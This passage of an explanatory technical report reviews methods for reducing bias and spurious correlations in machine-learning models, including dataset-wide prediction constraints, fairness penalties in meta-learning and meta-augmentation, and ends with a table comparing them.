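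Leino and colleagues measured how often the model predicts a class, not how its predictions differed between groups. A model that labels the right share of all faces attractive may still label too many women and too few men attractive. The method therefore suits a developer whose model over-predicts a class overall, but the developer still needs to check for gaps between groups afterwards. The experiments covered logistic regressions and two image networks, but no language models.

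### Constraining predictions across a whole dataset

If the weights are out of reach, a developer can correct the predictions. Zhao and colleagues require the share of men in each activity to stay close to a target:

target − 0.05 ≤ men predicted with the activity ÷ people predicted with the activity ≤ target + 0.05

The target is the share in the training data. No single photograph can satisfy or violate this rule, so the method has to consider all the predictions together. Comparing every possible combination of predictions would take too long, so Zhao and colleagues use an approximation called Lagrangian relaxation:

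1. Let the model choose the highest-scoring description of each image.
2. Compute the share of men for each activity.
3. Where a share is outside its limits, add a penalty to the combinations that push it there, in proportion to the size of the violation. Reduce a penalty, but never below zero, when the share is back within its limits.
4. Choose the best description of each image again, with the penalties subtracted from the scores.
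5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every share is within its limits, or for at most 100 rounds.

For example, if the model predicts too few male cooks, the penalty lowers the score of "woman cooking". This changes the description only for images where "man cooking" had a nearly equal score.

| Task | Outcomes outside the limits | Average amplification | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 activities | 149 → 102 | 0.042 → 0.025 | 24.14% → 24.01% |
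| 66 kinds of object | 38 → 16 | 0.040 → 0.021 | 45.40% → 45.38% |

Amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with hardly any loss of performance. But many outcomes remained outside their limits. The correction raised the share of men among predicted cooks only from 16% to 20%, well short of the training share. It was least effective for activities with little bias in the training data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the images contain the bias in these cases, and that a correction that doesn't account for their content can't remove it.

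For objects, Wang and Russakovsky's simple method of changing the cut-off reduced amplification far more than the constraints did, so it is the better method to try first. The constraints are more useful when different outcomes need different corrections.

Both approaches leave the model's internal features unchanged. If the target is the share in the training data, the constraints also preserve the bias in that data, although the developer can choose another target. The constraints need a large batch of inputs that resembles the training data, so they are awkward to use in a system that answers one request at a time. Zhao and colleagues tested them on image recognition. To use them on a language model, a developer would first have to turn its text into countable outcomes.

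### Changing a learned prior

In meta-learning, the developer controls the earlier tasks and can build a fairness requirement into what the model learns from them. Slack, Friedler and Givental (2019), in *Fair Meta-Learning*, do this with MAML, a method that looks for starting weights from which a model can learn a new task in one or a few steps. Their version, Fair-MAML, works like this:

1. Take a few examples from one task and make one training step from the current starting weights. The loss for this step is the ordinary loss plus γ times a fairness penalty.
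2. Measure the same combined loss for the updated model on new examples from that task.
3. After doing this for several tasks, adjust the starting weights to lower the total from step 2.

One penalty is 1 minus the average probability of a positive outcome that the model assigns to members of the protected group. If the average is 0.3, the penalty is 0.7. A second version averages only over members whose correct label is positive. Neither penalty takes the other group into account, so a large γ could push the protected group's rate of positive outcomes above the other group's. The developer needs to compare both groups' rates when choosing γ.

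Slack and colleagues tested Fair-MAML on predicting which communities in a US state have above-average violent crime, treating each state as a separate task. The sensitive attribute was whether African Americans were the largest or second-largest group in the community. After training on 25 states, the network adapted to each of five other states using data from 10 communities. It balanced accuracy and fairness better than a pre-trained network with the same penalties. A competing method, LAFTR, needed 30 communities to produce useful results and gave similar results with 50. The experiment shows that the idea can work but not that it scales, because the networks had only two hidden layers of 20 units and the results are averages of three runs.

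Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification*, limit the covariance between a protected attribute and the model's score, a measure of how closely the two vary together. For each task, they add a penalty when the covariance exceeds a small threshold. The table shows three meta-learning methods on handwritten characters, with five classes and one example of each:

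| Method | Accuracy without limit | With limit | Reported covariance without limit | With limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 98.1% | 89.4% | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Matching networks | 98.0% | 96.5% | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Prototypical networks | 98.5% | 86.4% | 0.44 | 0.10 |

The constraint lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 12.1 points, depending on the meta-learning method. The unconstrained models received the protected attribute as an input and the constrained ones did not, so some of the fall in covariance may come from this difference. The scale of the covariance is also unclear, since the covariance between a yes-or-no attribute and a score from 0 to 1 can't exceed 0.25. The researchers assigned the protected attribute to the images artificially, so the experiment provides some evidence about the constraint's effect on accuracy but very little about bias against people.

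Meta-augmentation addresses another problem, in which a meta-learned model ignores the examples it is given for a new task. This can happen if a single model can solve all the earlier tasks by memorising them. If dogs were always labelled 0 and cats 1 in the earlier tasks, the model can answer without using the examples, and it fails when a new task has different classes.

Rajendran and colleagues prevent this by changing the labels at random from task to task. In one task, dogs are 0 and cats are 1, and in the next they are swapped. Within a task, the support examples and the test questions use the same labels, so the model can get the answer only from the support examples. With five shuffled classes, an image alone leaves five equally likely labels, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of uncertainty, which the support set has to resolve. For tasks with numerical answers, the developer can add the same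 random number to every answer in a task.

Rajendran and colleagues tested MAML on Mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, giving it one example of each of five classes. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy was 30% when the labels never changed, 43% when they were shuffled within fixed groups of classes, and 46% when the groups were also mixed. On handwritten characters, the models reached 98% even without shuffling, as long as training stopped early, so shuffling matters less when there is enough data.

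This improves generalisation, not fairness. It could help with a model that keeps applying old patterns despite clear new evidence, like the networks that Bencomo and colleagues trained on remainders. But a model that relies more on its new examples will also be more affected by any bias in them, so the developer has to check the support set as well.

### Choosing a method

A developer who can label even a modest balanced set would naturally try retraining the last layer first, because it takes little compute and did about as well as group DRO. The other methods are mainly useful when the developer lacks group labels, access to the weights or a chance to retrain.

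| Condition | Method | Evidence | Main failure | Language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels for all training data | Group DRO with strong regularisation | Worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 88.3%, against 41.1% for standard training | The network memorises the data, or the developer has missed a group | BERT |
| Group labels for a balanced held-out set | Retraining the last layer | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1% | Earlier layers lack the core feature or remain sensitive to the spurious one | BERT |
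| No group labels, but some counterexamples | Product of experts with a weak model | Accuracy on non-entailed overlapping pairs from 26.7% to 56.4% | Lower accuracy on entailed pairs, and little gain if counterexamples are very rare | BERT |
| No group labels, free choice of training settings | Large learning rate | Less reliance on spurious features in artificial and image data | Little evidence for noisy core features | None |
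| Rare pattern that nobody has identified | Weight decay or input noise | Lower spurious score, but not zero | The model may also learn less from rare counterexamples | None |
| Trained model with accessible weights | Removing weak features | Over-prediction on CelebA from 7.7 to 0.2 points | No effect on some data, and no direct control of gaps between groups | None |
| Trained model with accessible scores for a large batch | Constraints across the dataset | Amplification down by 40.5% and 47.5% | Many outcomes stay outside their limits | None |
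| Control over meta-learning, with group labels | Fairness penalty or constraint | Good balance of accuracy and fairness from 10 examples in one small test | Loss of accuracy | None |
| Meta-learned model that ignores new examples | Meta-augmentation | Accuracy from 30% to 43% | Doesn't address fairness | None |
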